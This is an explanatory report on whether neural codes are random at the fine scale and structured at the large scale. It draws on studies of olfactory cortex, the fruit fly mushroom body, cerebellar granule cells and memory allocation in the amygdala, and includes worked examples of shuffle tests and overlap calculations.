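# Are learned neural representations random at the small scale and structured at the large scale?

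## What "random" and "structured" mean for a neural code

A neural code is the relation between what an animal perceives, remembers or does and the activity of its nerve cells. When a person learns the smell of an unfamiliar fruit, some set of neurons comes to respond to it, and activity in that set then signals that the fruit is present. Researchers can often find these neurons afterwards, but it is much less clear whether anyone could have predicted which neurons they would be from their position in the brain, their connections or their cell type. The same is unclear for the neurons that code a place or a written word, and for the units that represent a concept in an artificial neural network.

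In *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024) recorded 2,416 neurons in 17 patients who had electrodes in their brains ahead of possible epilepsy surgery, while the patients smelled 15 odours and an odourless control. In the piriform cortex, the largest part of the brain's olfactory cortex, about 40% of the neurons changed their firing with the identity of the odour. An expert could have predicted that this region would contain such neurons, but not which cells they would be, because nobody has found a layout by odour inside it.

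### Neurons, tuning and scale

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses along a fibre called an axon to other neurons, which it contacts at synapses. Its tuning, or selectivity, is how its response depends on features of the stimulus or task. Roland, Deneux and colleagues (2017), in *Odor identity coding by distributed ensembles of neurons in the mouse olfactory cortex*, measured tuning with calcium imaging, a method that makes neurons brighten under a microscope when they are active. They gave 13 odours to anaesthetised mice and followed 1,706 piriform neurons. Most of the neurons that became more active did so for only a few odours, though a small group (around 8.5%) responded to 12 or all 13. Piriform neurons can also be tuned to things other than smells. In *Acquisition of non-olfactory encoding improves odour discrimination in olfactory cortex*, animals learned a task in a virtual corridor,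 and afterwards some of their piriform neurons fired according to where the animal was, while others distinguished combinations of odour and context. Tuning to a combination of variables is called mixed selectivity.

A code is distributed when each item involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many items. It is sparse when only a small share of the neurons responds to any one item, and dense when most of them contribute. Mouse piriform cortex has about a million neurons, far more than anyone records at once, but *Complementary codes for odor identity and intensity in olfactory cortex* describes a way to tell sparse from dense codes using small random subsets of cells. With a sparse code, nearly every subset identifies odours badly and a few do it very well, whereas with a dense code nearly every subset does fairly well. The same study measured a population sparseness of 0.68 in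 awake mice, on a scale from 0 (all neurons respond equally) to 1 (only one neuron responds). That is considerably lower than an earlier figure from anaesthetised rats, so the apparent sparseness of a code may depend on the animal's state or species.

An arrangement can be orderly at one spatial scale and disordered at the next, so distances matter throughout this report. A synapse is less than a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. Neighbouring cell bodies in the cortex are very roughly 10 to 20 micrometres apart. A column, a narrow cylinder of cells running through the depth of the cortex, is a few hundred micrometres wide. A cortical area, a region distinguished by its connections, cell make-up and function, is millimetres across in a mouse and often centimetres across in a person. The whole human cortex is a folded sheet of around two thousand square centimetres.

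### Five things that can be random

The word "random" can refer to at least five claims about how neurons come to code a pattern, and a code can satisfy one without satisfying the others. Piriform cortex illustrates most of these claims.

The most familiar claim concerns position in the tissue. In the olfactory bulb, which relays signals from the nose to the cortex, position is informative. Each sensory neuron in the nose carries one type of odour receptor, and all the neurons with the same type send their axons to the same two glomeruli, which are small clusters of synapses, so an odour produces a recognisable map of active glomeruli. The piriform cortex lacks this map. Roland and colleagues found that neurons there with the same preferred odour were no closer together than expected by chance.

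Neurons may also fall into types by how they respond, even if neurons of the same type are not grouped together. When the same group varied the concentration of three odours over a 100-fold range, most of the population pattern changed, but some neurons kept signalling an odour's identity regardless of its strength. Such neurons were more common than expected by chance in piriform cortex, but not among the output cells of the bulb.

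Wiring can also be random or structured, and in the piriform cortex the inputs and outputs differ. *Odor Perception on the Two Sides of the Brain* (Schaffer, Stettler and colleagues, 2018) describes each piriform neuron as receiving signals from a random collection of glomeruli. The outputs have a good deal of order. For *Spatial segregation of piriform output neurons toward cognitive and emotional networks*, Chen and Wilson (2026) injected rats with two tracers that travel back along axons to the cell bodies. One marked neurons projecting to the basolateral amygdala, which is involved in emotional responses to odours, and the other marked neurons projecting to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, which processes the motivational significance of odours. The amygdala-projecting cells were concentrated towards the back of the piriform cortex and the orbitofrontal-projecting cells towards the front.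 In the layer where they overlapped most, about 28% of the 200-micrometre columns contained both kinds, but fewer than 0.1% of the labelled neurons carried both tracers. Tracers miss some cells, so the true share of neurons projecting to both areas may be larger, but it would have to be far larger to look like random allocation.

*Molecular signatures of neural connectivity in the olfactory cortex* reports that the genes a piriform neuron expresses predict where it projects, even in *reeler* mice, a mutant strain in which the neurons' positions are scrambled. Position therefore does not seem to determine a neuron's output target.

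A neural code can also be random with respect to content, meaning that which neurons come to represent something does not depend on what it is. Suppose the neurons that came to code the new fruit were simply the most excitable ones on the afternoon the person ate it. Someone who had measured excitability that morning could have predicted which neurons they would be, but would have made the same prediction for a new cheese, so the choice is predictable yet arbitrary with respect to content. Recordings made after learning cannot show on their own whether a code is random in this sense. In *Experience-dependent evolution of odor mixture representations in piriform cortex*, Berners-Lee, Shtrahman and colleagues (2023) trained mice to pick out one odour mixture from hundreds of others and found that a significant proportion of neurons in the posterior piriform cortex distinguished the target from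 the rest. Finding out whether the same neurons would have done so for another target requires a different experiment.

The last property is repeatability, which is whether the same item would occupy the same neurons in another individual, or in another training run of an artificial network. Random input wiring implies that it would not. *Odor Perception on the Two Sides of the Brain* points out that the piriform code for an odour would then differ between individuals and even between the two hemispheres of one individual. The comparison between hemispheres is cleaner, because people also differ in their odour receptors. *Cortical field maps across human sensory cortex* gives about 400 types of human odour receptor and a variation of about 30% in the receptor genes from person to person, so two people's codes could differ even if their cortical wiring followed identical rules.

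### A small invented population

Two hypothetical animals each have twelve neurons in a row, numbered 1 to 12. Neurons 1 to 6 send their axons to the amygdala and neurons 7 to 12 to the orbitofrontal cortex. Each smell activates four neurons.

| Smell | Active neurons in animal A | Active neurons in animal B |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 2, 3, 8, 11 | 1, 3, 7, 10 |
| Lime | 3, 5, 8, 11 | 1, 3, 9, 10 |
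| Smoke | 4, 6, 7, 12 | 4, 5, 8, 12 |

Neurons for different smells are mixed along the row, so a neuron's position doesn't predict its smell. The two animals have one neuron in common for lemon, one for lime and two for smoke, an average of 4/3 per smell. Two independent random draws of four neurons from twelve would also have 4 × 4/12 = 4/3 in common on average. The assignment of smells therefore looks random both in position and in repeatability across animals.

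But a neuron's position perfectly predicts where its output goes. In both animals, lemon and lime share three active neurons, while smoke shares none with either. This pattern of similarities between population responses is the code's representational geometry, and it is identical in A and B even though most of the active neurons are different.

### The shuffle test

Researchers usually test a claim of randomness by shuffling the feature that might be orderly. They choose a statistic, compute it on the real data, and recompute it after each of many random shuffles. The p value is the fraction of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. If the real value falls well within the range of the shuffled values, the data show no sign of the order that shuffling destroys.

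One way to test whether the overlap between lemon and lime in animal A is due to chance is to redraw the four lime neurons at random from all twelve. Of the 495 possible sets of four, 32 share exactly three neurons with lemon and one shares all four. An overlap of three or more therefore occurs by chance in 33 of 495 draws, or 1 in 15, which most scientists would not find convincing. The probability of it occurring by chance in both animals independently is 1 in 225, which is more interesting.

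Another possible shuffle moves whole neurons around the row, with each keeping its responses to all three smells. This is the right shuffle for testing position, but it cannot test overlap. A shuffle test is informative only if the shuffle could change the measured quantity, and moving a neuron does not change which smells activate it, so the overlap would stay the same in any brain.

To find the scale at which order appears, the experimenter restricts the shuffle. Neurons or synapses swap places only within some radius *r*, or only within a group such as a cell type, which preserves all order above that level. If no measured property changes, the assignment is effectively random below *r*. The experimenter then widens the radius until a property changes. For example, *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* reports modest effects in the wiring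 diagram of a fruit fly's olfactory learning centre once the radius exceeds about 10 micrometres.

Roland and colleagues ran a positional test. At each of six imaging sites, they labelled every odour-responsive neuron with its preferred odour and measured the average distance from each neuron to the nearest one with the same preference. They compared this with 1,000 shuffled maps of the same site. The p values were 0.49, 0.81, 0.09, 0.21, 0.91 and 0.79, so no site showed significant clustering. To check that the test wasn't simply too weak, they simulated clustered maps in which each odour's neurons could occupy only three or four of 16 sub-areas, and the test detected this clustering easily. But confining an odour to a quarter of the field or less is fairly strong clustering, though the paper calls it subtle, and the test could have missed a slighter bias.

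Despite this disorder, the neurons carried information about the odour. A linear classifier, which only takes a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, identified the odour correctly on 94% of trials using neurons from all six sites.

### Random relative to what?

The Simons Foundation's *In Olfactory System, a Balance of Randomness and Order* (2020) describes random connections as ones with no discernible systematic structure at a fine spatial scale. Whether structure is discernible depends on what was measured. A pattern that the embryo's growth determined down to the last synapse would pass for random if nobody had measured the variable that determined it. Connections are "effectively random" if particular measurements can't distinguish them from a particular null model, meaning the kind of disorder that the shuffle produces, whether or not the connections had causes.

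A map of the piriform cortex coloured by preferred odour looks like noise, but a map of the same region coloured by output target has an obvious gradient from front to back. An experimenter with only the first map might have concluded that position in the piriform cortex doesn't matter.

Leaving out a variable can also cause the opposite mistake, which is to see the wrong kind of order. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples. If the experiment uses a variety in which the red apples tend to be ripe and the green ones are not, neurons that respond to colour will be mistaken for ripeness neurons. Telling the two apart requires apples that can be both green and ripe. A cluster of "ripeness cells" found with the first variety would be a real cluster,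 but of neurons that respond to colour.

Wiring can also be ordered in ways that the positions of neurons don't reveal. Grimaud, Dorrell and colleagues (2024), in *Bilateral Alignment of Receptive Fields in the Olfactory Cortex*, delivered 15 odours to one nostril at a time in awake mice and recorded single neurons in the olfactory cortex. Many neurons responded similarly to the two nostrils, and a decoder fitted to signals from one side worked very well on the other. There is no map to line up the two sides, so something else must match them. In the group's computational model, purely random connections could not produce the match, but Hebbian plasticity, the strengthening of synapses between neurons that are active together, readily did. If that explanation is right, the order came from experience and was not in the circuit before the animal had smelled anything, so an assignment can be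 far from random even though it could not have been predicted beforehand.

### The claim and its two rivals

The claim under test is that learned neural codes are random at the small scale and structured at the large scale. "Random" here means that, below some distance or within some group of similar cells, which neuron will come to represent which item is effectively a matter of chance before learning. "Structured" means that the division of labour between areas and pathways is regular enough to predict. The smell of a new fruit, for example, will engage the piriform cortex, but which of its million neurons respond is close to random. If the claim is right, no genome could specify in advance which cells will represent a learned concept. The claim still allows neurons to have distinct roles after learning, and a cortical area to have some structure before it.

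One rival view holds that order extends to the single neuron, and that a code looks random only because researchers have not yet measured the right variables. The history of piriform cortex gives this some support, since researchers found order related to output targets, gene expression and matching between the two nostrils in tissue that had looked disordered. But proponents can always appeal to another unmeasured variable, so the view is testable only if they name one that predicts, before learning, which neurons will represent a particular new item.

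The other rival view is that the order lies mainly in population geometry, not in anatomy at any scale. Schaffer and colleagues found that similarities between odours are preserved when signals from the bulb pass through seemingly random wiring, which an animal needs if it is to treat similar smells alike. According to the Simons Foundation, Sandeep Robert Datta's group at Harvard found that some pairs of odours in mice kept their similarity in weakened form, as expected from random wiring. Other pairs became more alike in the piriform cortex than in the bulb. When the group blocked synaptic transmission within the piriform cortex, its responses to those pairs became more like the bulb's, which suggests that connections inside the cortex had been reshaping the geometry.

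This second rival is compatible with everything in the main claim about small-scale arbitrariness. The two differ about the large scale, specifically whether an observer can infer much about what a population codes from its area, pathway and cell type, or has to compare the population's responses to many items to find any order.

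## Circuits that mix their inputs at random before learning

The fruit fly *Drosophila* is the best animal for testing whether neurons come to represent patterns at random, because its brain is small enough for anatomists to trace most of its connections synapse by synapse. Flies use their mushroom bodies, two structures, one on each side of the brain, to learn which smells predict food or harm. The main cells there combine signals from different odour receptors before the fly has learned anything about a smell, and learning then acts on those combinations.

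### From the antenna to the output neurons

Signals from the fly's antennae first reach glomeruli, as signals from the mouse's nose do. The fly has about 50 types of glomeruli. Around 150 projection neurons, most of which collect from a single glomerulus, carry the signals deeper into the brain, mainly to the lateral horn and the mushroom body. The lateral horn handles innate reactions to smells, and the review *Drosophila olfaction* describes its wiring as stereotyped, meaning much the same in every fly. In the mushroom body, the projection neurons contact the Kenyon cells.

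*The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* reports 1,927 Kenyon cells in one hemisphere of one fly. In the calyx, the main input region, each cell has between five and six claw-shaped endings on average. Each claw wraps around one bouton, a swelling on a projection neuron's axon that releases transmitter. A Kenyon cell fires only when several of its inputs are active together. Feedback inhibition spreads across the whole population, so the more Kenyon cells fire, the harder it is for others to fire. An odour therefore activates only a small percentage of the cells, roughly 5%.

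The axons of the Kenyon cells run side by side past the output neurons, which come in 34 types and divide the bundle into 15 compartments. Some output neurons drive the fly towards a smell and others drive it away. Dopamine neurons signal reward or punishment to particular compartments. If dopamine arrives while a Kenyon cell is active, the cell's synapses onto the output neurons in that compartment generally weaken. In this way, a shock paired with a smell can reduce the fly's drive towards that smell without changing the connections from projection neurons to Kenyon cells.

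### How many cells two odours share

Suppose two unrelated odours each activate 100 of 2,000 Kenyon cells, and the two sets are independent. Each cell in the first set has a 100/2,000 chance of also being in the second, so the odours share 100 × 100/2,000 = 5 cells on average. Only about one pair of odours in 40 would share ten or more.

If training on one odour weakened the synapses from all 100 of its active cells onto the output neurons, about a twentieth of a second odour's synapses would be weakened too. With a dense code, in which each odour activated 1,000 of the 2,000 cells, the two odours would share 500 cells on average, and half of the second odour's synapses would be weakened. The fly could then hardly learn about one smell without learning the same thing about all the others.

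Real odours are often related, though, and in a simplified model random mixing reduces the overlap between them. Suppose each odour activates 10 of 50 glomeruli, and each Kenyon cell receives input from two different glomeruli chosen at random and fires only if both are active. An odour then activates a fraction (10/50) × (9/49) of the cells, or about 73 of 2,000. If two odours share five active glomeruli, a cell responds to both odours only when both its inputs come from those five, which is true of about 16 cells. The overlap therefore falls from 50% among the glomeruli to 22% among the Kenyon cells. For two odours that share two active glomeruli, it falls from 20% to about 2%.

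Theorists call this reduction in overlap "pattern separation". It preserves the odours' relative similarity, so the pair that was more alike in the glomeruli is still more alike in the Kenyon cells. A second fly with different random wiring would show nearly the same overlaps in different cells.

### Why random mixtures help a learner

The idea comes from work on the cerebellum, a region at the back of the vertebrate brain that is important for learning movements. Around 1970, David Marr and James Albus separately proposed that its granule cells, which outnumber their inputs, recode incoming signals so that different patterns overlap less. Purkinje cells, which learn from the granule cells, could then store one pattern without disrupting the others. *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls this arrangement the "Marr motif" and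 lists the hippocampus, the piriform cortex and the vertical lobe of the octopus brain as other examples.

Besides reducing overlap, mixing inputs lets an output neuron produce responses that it couldn't produce from the separate inputs. Suppose an output neuron adds up weighted inputs and responds if the total passes a threshold. It should respond to smell A alone and to smell B alone, but not to the blend of both or when there is no smell. If its only inputs are one neuron for A and one for B, no weights will work, because two inputs that each pass the threshold alone will also pass it together. Adding a cell that fires only for the blend solves the problem, since that cell can have a strong negative weight. Kenyon cells resemble this extra cell because they combine inputs and have their own threshold.

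Nobody knows in advance which blends will matter to a particular fly, so it helps to have cells for many different ones. There are about 18 million ways to pick six glomeruli out of 51, and 2,000 cells can cover only a tiny fraction. Random selection gives a varied sample without a genetic instruction for each cell. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* makes the related point that capacity grows from the number of receptor genes to the number of combinations among them.

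Theorists measure the variety of a population's responses by its dimension. They record or simulate the responses of all the neurons to many stimuli, and compute how much each pair of neurons varies together. The resulting table is the covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the amounts of variance along independent directions of population activity. The dimension is then

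D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

For three neurons that vary equally and independently, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 1, and the dimension D is 9/3 = 3. If the three always rise and fall together, the eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0, and D = 9/9 = 1, because the second and third neurons add nothing to the first. Eigenvalues of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 give D = 9/4.5 = 2. A higher dimension generally makes it easier for an output neuron to separate arbitrary groups of stimuli using a weighted sum.

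Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal degrees of synaptic connectivity*, used this measure to study how many inputs each cell should have. The calculated dimension of both Kenyon cells and granule cells peaked at roughly the small numbers of inputs that anatomists find. Some mixing is necessary, because a cell with one input only copies a glomerulus. But if each cell draws *K* inputs at random from *N* glomeruli, two cells share on average a fraction *K*/*N* of their inputs. With 50 glomeruli, this is 12% for six inputs and 50% for 25. Six inputs already allow far more combinations than there are cells, so further inputs mostly make the cells' responses more alike.

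The result depends on the input connections staying fixed while the output connections learn. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found that dense wiring becomes better when supervised learning, which is guided by an error or teaching signal, can also adjust the input synapses. Their theory therefore supports random mixing in circuits whose input connections stay fixed, but not in every network that learns.

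### How far the fly's wiring is from random

None of this shows that the fly's wiring is random. Anatomists made the first sizeable test in 2013 by tracing the inputs of one Kenyon cell in each of 200 flies. Zheng and colleagues recount that the tracing succeeded for about half of each cell's claws and revealed no structure, except that some types of projection neuron had more targets than others. No two of the traced cells had the same combination of inputs, but this is weak evidence for randomness. With millions of possible combinations, a sample of 200 cells would probably contain no duplicates even if the wiring had a fair amount of order.

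Electron microscopy later made it possible to examine most of the connections in a single brain. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body* compares the real table of connections from projection neurons to Kenyon cells with shuffled versions in which each Kenyon cell kept its number of inputs and each projection neuron kept its overall frequency of connection. The comparison used principal components analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. If many Kenyon cells had similar sets of inputs, the first few patterns would account for more of the variation in the real table than in the shuffled ones, and three patterns did. Much of the excess came from differences between the three main classes of Kenyon cell, named γ, α′/β′ and α/β after the parts of the mushroom body their axons reach. The α′/β′ and α/β cells received input from a more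 uneven mixture of glomeruli than the γ cells did.

To locate the remaining order in space, the same work applied the radius-limited shuffle from the previous section to the claws. As the radius *r* grew, it measured how evenly the Kenyon cells' inputs represented the different glomeruli and the dimension of the cells' responses to simulated odours. Both were somewhat lower in the real wiring than in the shuffled wiring once *r* passed the roughly 10 micrometres mentioned earlier. The effect was strongest in the α/β and α′/β′ cells and minimal in the γ cells, and it did not noticeably carry over to the Kenyon cells' connections with the output neurons. However, the simulated odours activated random sets of projection neurons, so the test could easily miss order that matters only for a certain kind of odour.

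Zheng and colleagues traced 7,102 claws belonging to 1,356 Kenyon cells in a different fly and compared the connections with several null models. They found that a group of projection neuron types, nearly all responsive mainly to food smells, connected to the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance. The excess was mainly in the α/β and α′/β′ cells.

The table gives the number of claws that connected to this food-related group, in the real fly and in two of the null models.

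| Wiring | Rule for each claw | Claws connected to the food-related group |
|---|---|---|
| Random bouton model | Any bouton in the calyx | About 1,422 |
| Local random model | One of the five nearest boutons | About 1,891 |
| Real fly | Observed connections | 1,916 |

The real number is about 35% higher than in the first model. The local model still picks boutons at random, but only from the claw's immediate surroundings. It reproduces about 95% of the excess because boutons of the food-related types lie close together, and the branches of the α/β and α′/β′ cells lie mostly in the same area. When Zheng and colleagues compared the real wiring with the local model, the food-related inputs no longer stood out as a group. A small difference remained in how many of these inputs each Kenyon cell received.

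The wiring of Kenyon cells is one of the clearest anatomical examples of small-scale randomness and large-scale order. Development determines which axons and which classes of Kenyon cell occupy a territory, but within it the connections look nearly random. Knowing a cell's class and position would make it possible to guess its inputs better than chance, but not to identify the particular five or six.

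In simulation, the order in the wiring made artificial odours harder to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues tested networks with each kind of wiring, and the more realistic ones made more errors than an idealised network in which every glomerulus contributed equally. Their performance recovered when the signals came only through the over-represented, largely food-related types. The fly may give up some ability to distinguish arbitrary smells in return for denser coverage of the smells it meets most, but this is speculation, and the simulations left out the many feedback connections within the calyx.

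*Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* (Cheng, Charng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most structured account so far. The study used the same fly brain in which the radius-limited shuffle had shown modest effects, and sorted 52 glomeruli by the class of Kenyon cell they favoured. Food-related projection neurons connected to all three classes. Another group, which included some that respond to pheromones, connected mainly to γ cells. The γ cells therefore receive a broad mixture of inputs, while the α/β cells receive inputs biased towards food.

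The γ cells had significantly more or fewer connections than expected with 36 of the 52 glomeruli, and the α/β cells with 39. These counts make the wiring look more orderly than it is, because with thousands of connections even a mild bias is statistically significant. The bias is also mostly between classes of cells, so knowing that a cell is a γ cell narrows down its likely inputs but doesn't determine them.

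Cheng and colleagues also worked out why the early tracing had found no order. They drew smaller samples from the full wiring diagram and repeated their test. To detect the order, they needed at least 80 to 100 cells of a single class, with most of their connections known. When half of the connections were missing, they could not detect the order among γ cells, even with every γ cell in the sample. A sample like the 2013 one looked random. Zheng and colleagues had reached the same conclusion by thinning their own data. The older result is therefore better read as ruling out strong order than as showing that there was none.

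In the brain that Zheng's group traced, the food-related inputs favoured α/β and α′/β′ cells more narrowly than in the other brain. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete tracing. This is plausible, since the γ cells in that brain had only about half as many traced claws, but two flies are a very small sample.

### What the wiring means for responses

The class-level order affects activity. Cheng and colleagues combined the wiring diagram with published measurements of receptor responses to predict how strongly each class would respond to eight odours, then checked the predictions by calcium imaging in live flies. The predicted differences between classes accounted for a little over half of the variation in the measured differences (r² = 0.57), while shuffled networks did not reproduce them. As a group, α/β cells respond more strongly than γ cells to certain fruity esters,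 and this holds across flies. The experiment did not determine which individual α/β cells respond.

Visual wiring is also random at one level and structured at another. A minority of Kenyon cells receive mainly visual signals, and *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that they too connect at random to the inputs available to them. But development restricts which inputs are available. Of the 7,851 visual projection neurons in a complete fly brain, only 469 (about 6%) supply one major group of visual Kenyon cells, directly or through an intermediate neuron.

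Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, found that output neurons respond similarly across flies even though individual Kenyon cells don't. This similarity doesn't depend on learning, so randomness in the Kenyon cells need not cause each fly to begin life with its own arbitrary reactions to smells. The similarity arises because each output neuron adds up the activity of many Kenyon cells. An odour that activates more Kenyon cells than another odour in one fly tends to do so in other flies, and a sum over hundreds of cells depends little on which ones they are.

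### Granule cells in the cerebellum

Researchers have tested the wiring of the cerebellum, where the theory began, less completely. Each granule cell receives about four inputs from axons called mossy fibres. A Purkinje cell receives roughly 100,000 times as many inputs as a granule cell. In simulations, Billings, Piasini and colleagues (2014, *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding*) found that granule cells were best able to produce a sparse code without losing information when each cell had few inputs and a firing threshold that adjusted to overall activity.

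Models of this circuit have usually limited how far apart connected cells can be. In *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, for example, the simulated granule cells connect at random, but only to mossy fibre endings roughly 15 micrometres away. The real connections seem to be more ordered than those in the models. In 2023 Wei-Chung Allen Lee's group at Harvard Medical School published an electron-microscope reconstruction of part of the mouse cerebellum, in which granule cells shared inputs more often than they would if wired at random. The group's simulations suggested that this redundancy protects the code against noise while reducing its capacity only slightly.

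*Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* points out that the standard theoretical calculations assume the task is to sort random, high-dimensional patterns into categories. That reasonably describes learning which smells are dangerous. It fits less well with adjusting the force of a reach, where similar situations need similar responses and too much pattern separation would keep useful learning in one situation from carrying over to the next.

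### Learning patterns that no odour produced

If the assignment of Kenyon cells to odours is arbitrary, the output neurons should be able to learn from any sufficiently distinct set of active cells, including sets that no natural smell would produce. In *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies*, Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020) tested this in flies with thermogenetics, using temperature to switch on genetically selected neurons and so create arbitrary patterns of input to the mushroom body. These patterns could serve as conditioned stimuli, the cues that an animal learns to associate with a reward or punishment.

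Gloria Choi, Richard Axel and colleagues at Columbia University had carried out a similar experiment on the piriform cortex of mice in 2011. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive channel into a scattered subset of neurons, regardless of which odours the cells responded to. They then used light to activate these neurons without any smell present. When the experimenters paired the light with a shock, the mice learned to flee from the light, and when they paired it with a reward, the mice learned to seek the reward. Mice could also learn different responses to the activation of two separate sets of neurons.

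Both experiments show that downstream circuits can attach a meaning to an arbitrary set of active cells. They are weaker evidence about how real odours come to activate particular cells, because a circuit that can learn from any pattern can also learn from an orderly one. They do rule out a fixed arrangement in which some piriform neurons can lead only to approach and others only to avoidance.

### Order in the piriform cortex

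Random mixing is plausible in the piriform cortex because its neurons receive input from scattered glomeruli and form no visible map of odours. Even within one mouse, the neurons that respond to an odour change gradually over weeks. But the evidence for random wiring long consisted of reconstructions of a few dozen neurons, and the fly work shows that a small sample can easily hide moderate order.

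In 2022 a group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, led by Alexei Koulakov and Dinu Albeanu, greatly enlarged the sample. They labelled each neuron with its own short genetic sequence, or barcode, and then read the barcodes in the regions its axon reached. This gave them the projections of 5,309 output neurons of the olfactory bulb and 30,433 of the piriform cortex. Bulb neurons that projected to a given position along the piriform cortex's front-to-back axis also tended to project to particular regions outside it, and piriform neurons at that position tended to project to the same regions.

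Chen and Wilson saw a front-to-back gradient in the rat's piriform outputs, and this result shows that the inputs follow a matching gradient. Signals that reach the front of the piriform cortex belong to a different pathway from those that reach the back, and the two pathways may serve different purposes. But the barcodes carried no information about odours, so they could not show whether lemon and smoke use different positions.

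The chemical relationships between odours are reflected instead in how similar the responses to them are. Sandeep Robert Datta's group tested odours chosen for their measured chemical properties, and reported in 2020 that chemically related odours evoked correlated activity in the piriform cortex. The cortex's grouping of odours also matched the mice's perception better than the olfactory bulb's did.

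The pattern of similarities between odour responses was much the same from mouse to mouse. Knowing the chemistry of two odours therefore helps predict how similar their piriform responses will be in a mouse that nobody has yet recorded, but not which cells will respond. Exposure to odours, without any reward or punishment, could change the pattern.

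## How particular neurons are recruited to a memory

Before a fly has learned anything about a smell, the wiring into its mushroom body largely determines which Kenyon cells will respond to that smell. In the amygdala and hippocampus of mammals, much of the selection of neurons for a memory happens in the hours around learning. Experimenters can change which neurons are selected, so they can test what the selection depends on, including whether it depends on what the animal is learning.

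### Tagging and reactivating an engram

An engram is the set of neurons that an experience changes and whose later activity supports recall of that experience. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (Colón, Famuyide and Eisch, 2026) sets two conditions for using the word: silencing the neurons should impair recall, and activating them artificially should produce it. Neurons don't qualify just because they were active during the experience.

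To find neurons that may have been recruited to a memory, researchers use genes such as *c-Fos* and *Arc*, which a neuron switches on briefly after strong activity. They attach the DNA that turns on one of these genes to another gene, such as one for a channel that makes the neuron fire when light reaches it. A drug usually controls when this tagging can happen, so that only neurons active during training acquire the channel. In the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus that receives most of its input from the cortex, a single experience typically activates 2–4% of the main cells. Experimenters tagged these cells while a mouse received shocks in one box. When they later shone light on the cells in a different box, the mouse froze, the usual sign of fear in rodents.

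Tagging identifies neurons only after they have joined the memory. To find out why they joined, experimenters have to intervene beforehand.

### Competition in the amygdala

Most of these interventions targeted the lateral amygdala, where signals about a tone and a shock come together. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2013) reports that about 70% of neurons there receive the sensory input. Only about a quarter of all neurons there show the synaptic changes that go with learning, so roughly two-thirds of those that receive the input take no part.

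In 2007 Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested whether a protein called CREB affects which neurons are recruited to a memory. CREB is a transcription factor, meaning that it binds to DNA and regulates how active certain genes are. Mice that lack its main forms are poor at learning to fear a tone. The group injected such mice with a virus that added CREB to about 18% of lateral amygdala neurons, regardless of what those neurons responded to, and the mice then learned normally. To see which neurons had taken part, the group looked for fresh *Arc* RNA, which remains in a cell's nucleus for only a few minutes after the cell is active. Neurons with added CREB were about ten times as likely as their neighbours to contain it. In normal mice, extra CREB made a neuron about three times as likely to contain it, and a defective form made it about one-twelfth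 as likely. The group also checked that CREB did not switch on *Arc* by itself.

Even with a threefold bias, which neurons join a memory still depends a lot on chance. Suppose 20% of neurons carry extra CREB, these neurons are three times as likely as the others to join the memory, and 20% of all neurons join. Then about 43% of the neurons with extra CREB join, compared with 14% of the others. Neurons with extra CREB make up about 43% of the engram, compared with 20% if there were no bias.

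Extra CREB changed which neurons joined the memory, but not how many. Lowering CREB in about 18% of neurons in normal mice did not impair the memory, which *NEURONS VIE FOR RECRUITMENT*, a journal's commentary on the experiment, attributes to the remaining neurons outcompeting the weakened ones. In the usual account, the more excitable neurons fire first and activate inhibitory cells, which suppress neighbouring neurons. Synapses onto the neurons that fired grow stronger, so the same neurons respond when the tone returns. Inhibition would also explain why the size of the engram stays fixed. Colón and colleagues describe experiments in the dentate gyrus in which one class of inhibitory neuron controlled how many cells joined.

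A neuron can be active during recall without being necessary for it. In *Selective Erasure of a Fear Memory* (Han, Kushner and colleagues, 2009), the Toronto group gave neurons extra CREB and sensitivity to diphtheria toxin, trained the mice, and then killed those neurons. The mice largely stopped freezing to the tone, and the memory did not come back within 12 days. Killing a similar number of neurons without extra CREB had no such effect. The mice could learn the fear again afterwards, so the amygdala still worked.

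Zhou, Won and colleagues (2009), in *CREB regulates excitability and the allocation of memory to subsets of neurons in the amygdala*, reversibly silenced neurons that had extra CREB. Their virus reached about 20% of lateral amygdala neurons and added CREB and a fruit fly receptor that lets a peptide silence the cell. During the tone, mice froze 65% of the time if given saline before the test and 41% if given the peptide. The peptide had no effect in control mice whose virus carried no CREB. If the experimenters silenced the CREB neurons during training, silencing them again at the test had no further effect, so extra CREB made a neuron more likely to join the memory only if it could fire while the mouse was learning.

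The same group recorded from individual neurons to find the source of this advantage. Given the same injected current, 62% of CREB neurons fired more than six times, compared with 19% of controls. Signals from the thalamus, which relays the tone, were no stronger in CREB neurons than in their neighbours before training, but were stronger afterwards. These results fit the idea that neurons are recruited because they are excitable, and that learning then strengthens their synapses.

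But CREB affects many genes, so it could have influenced recruitment by some route other than excitability. Sargin, Mercaldo and colleagues (2013), in *CREB regulates spine density of lateral amygdala neurons*, linked it to the number of dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which most excitatory synapses sit. A neuron with more spines might receive more input. A more direct test was to change excitability itself, which Yiu, Mercaldo and colleagues (2014) did by several methods in *Neurons Are Recruited to a Memory Trace Based on Relative Neuronal Excitability*. Each method made the altered neurons more likely to be recruited, and activating those neurons later was enough to bring back the fear.

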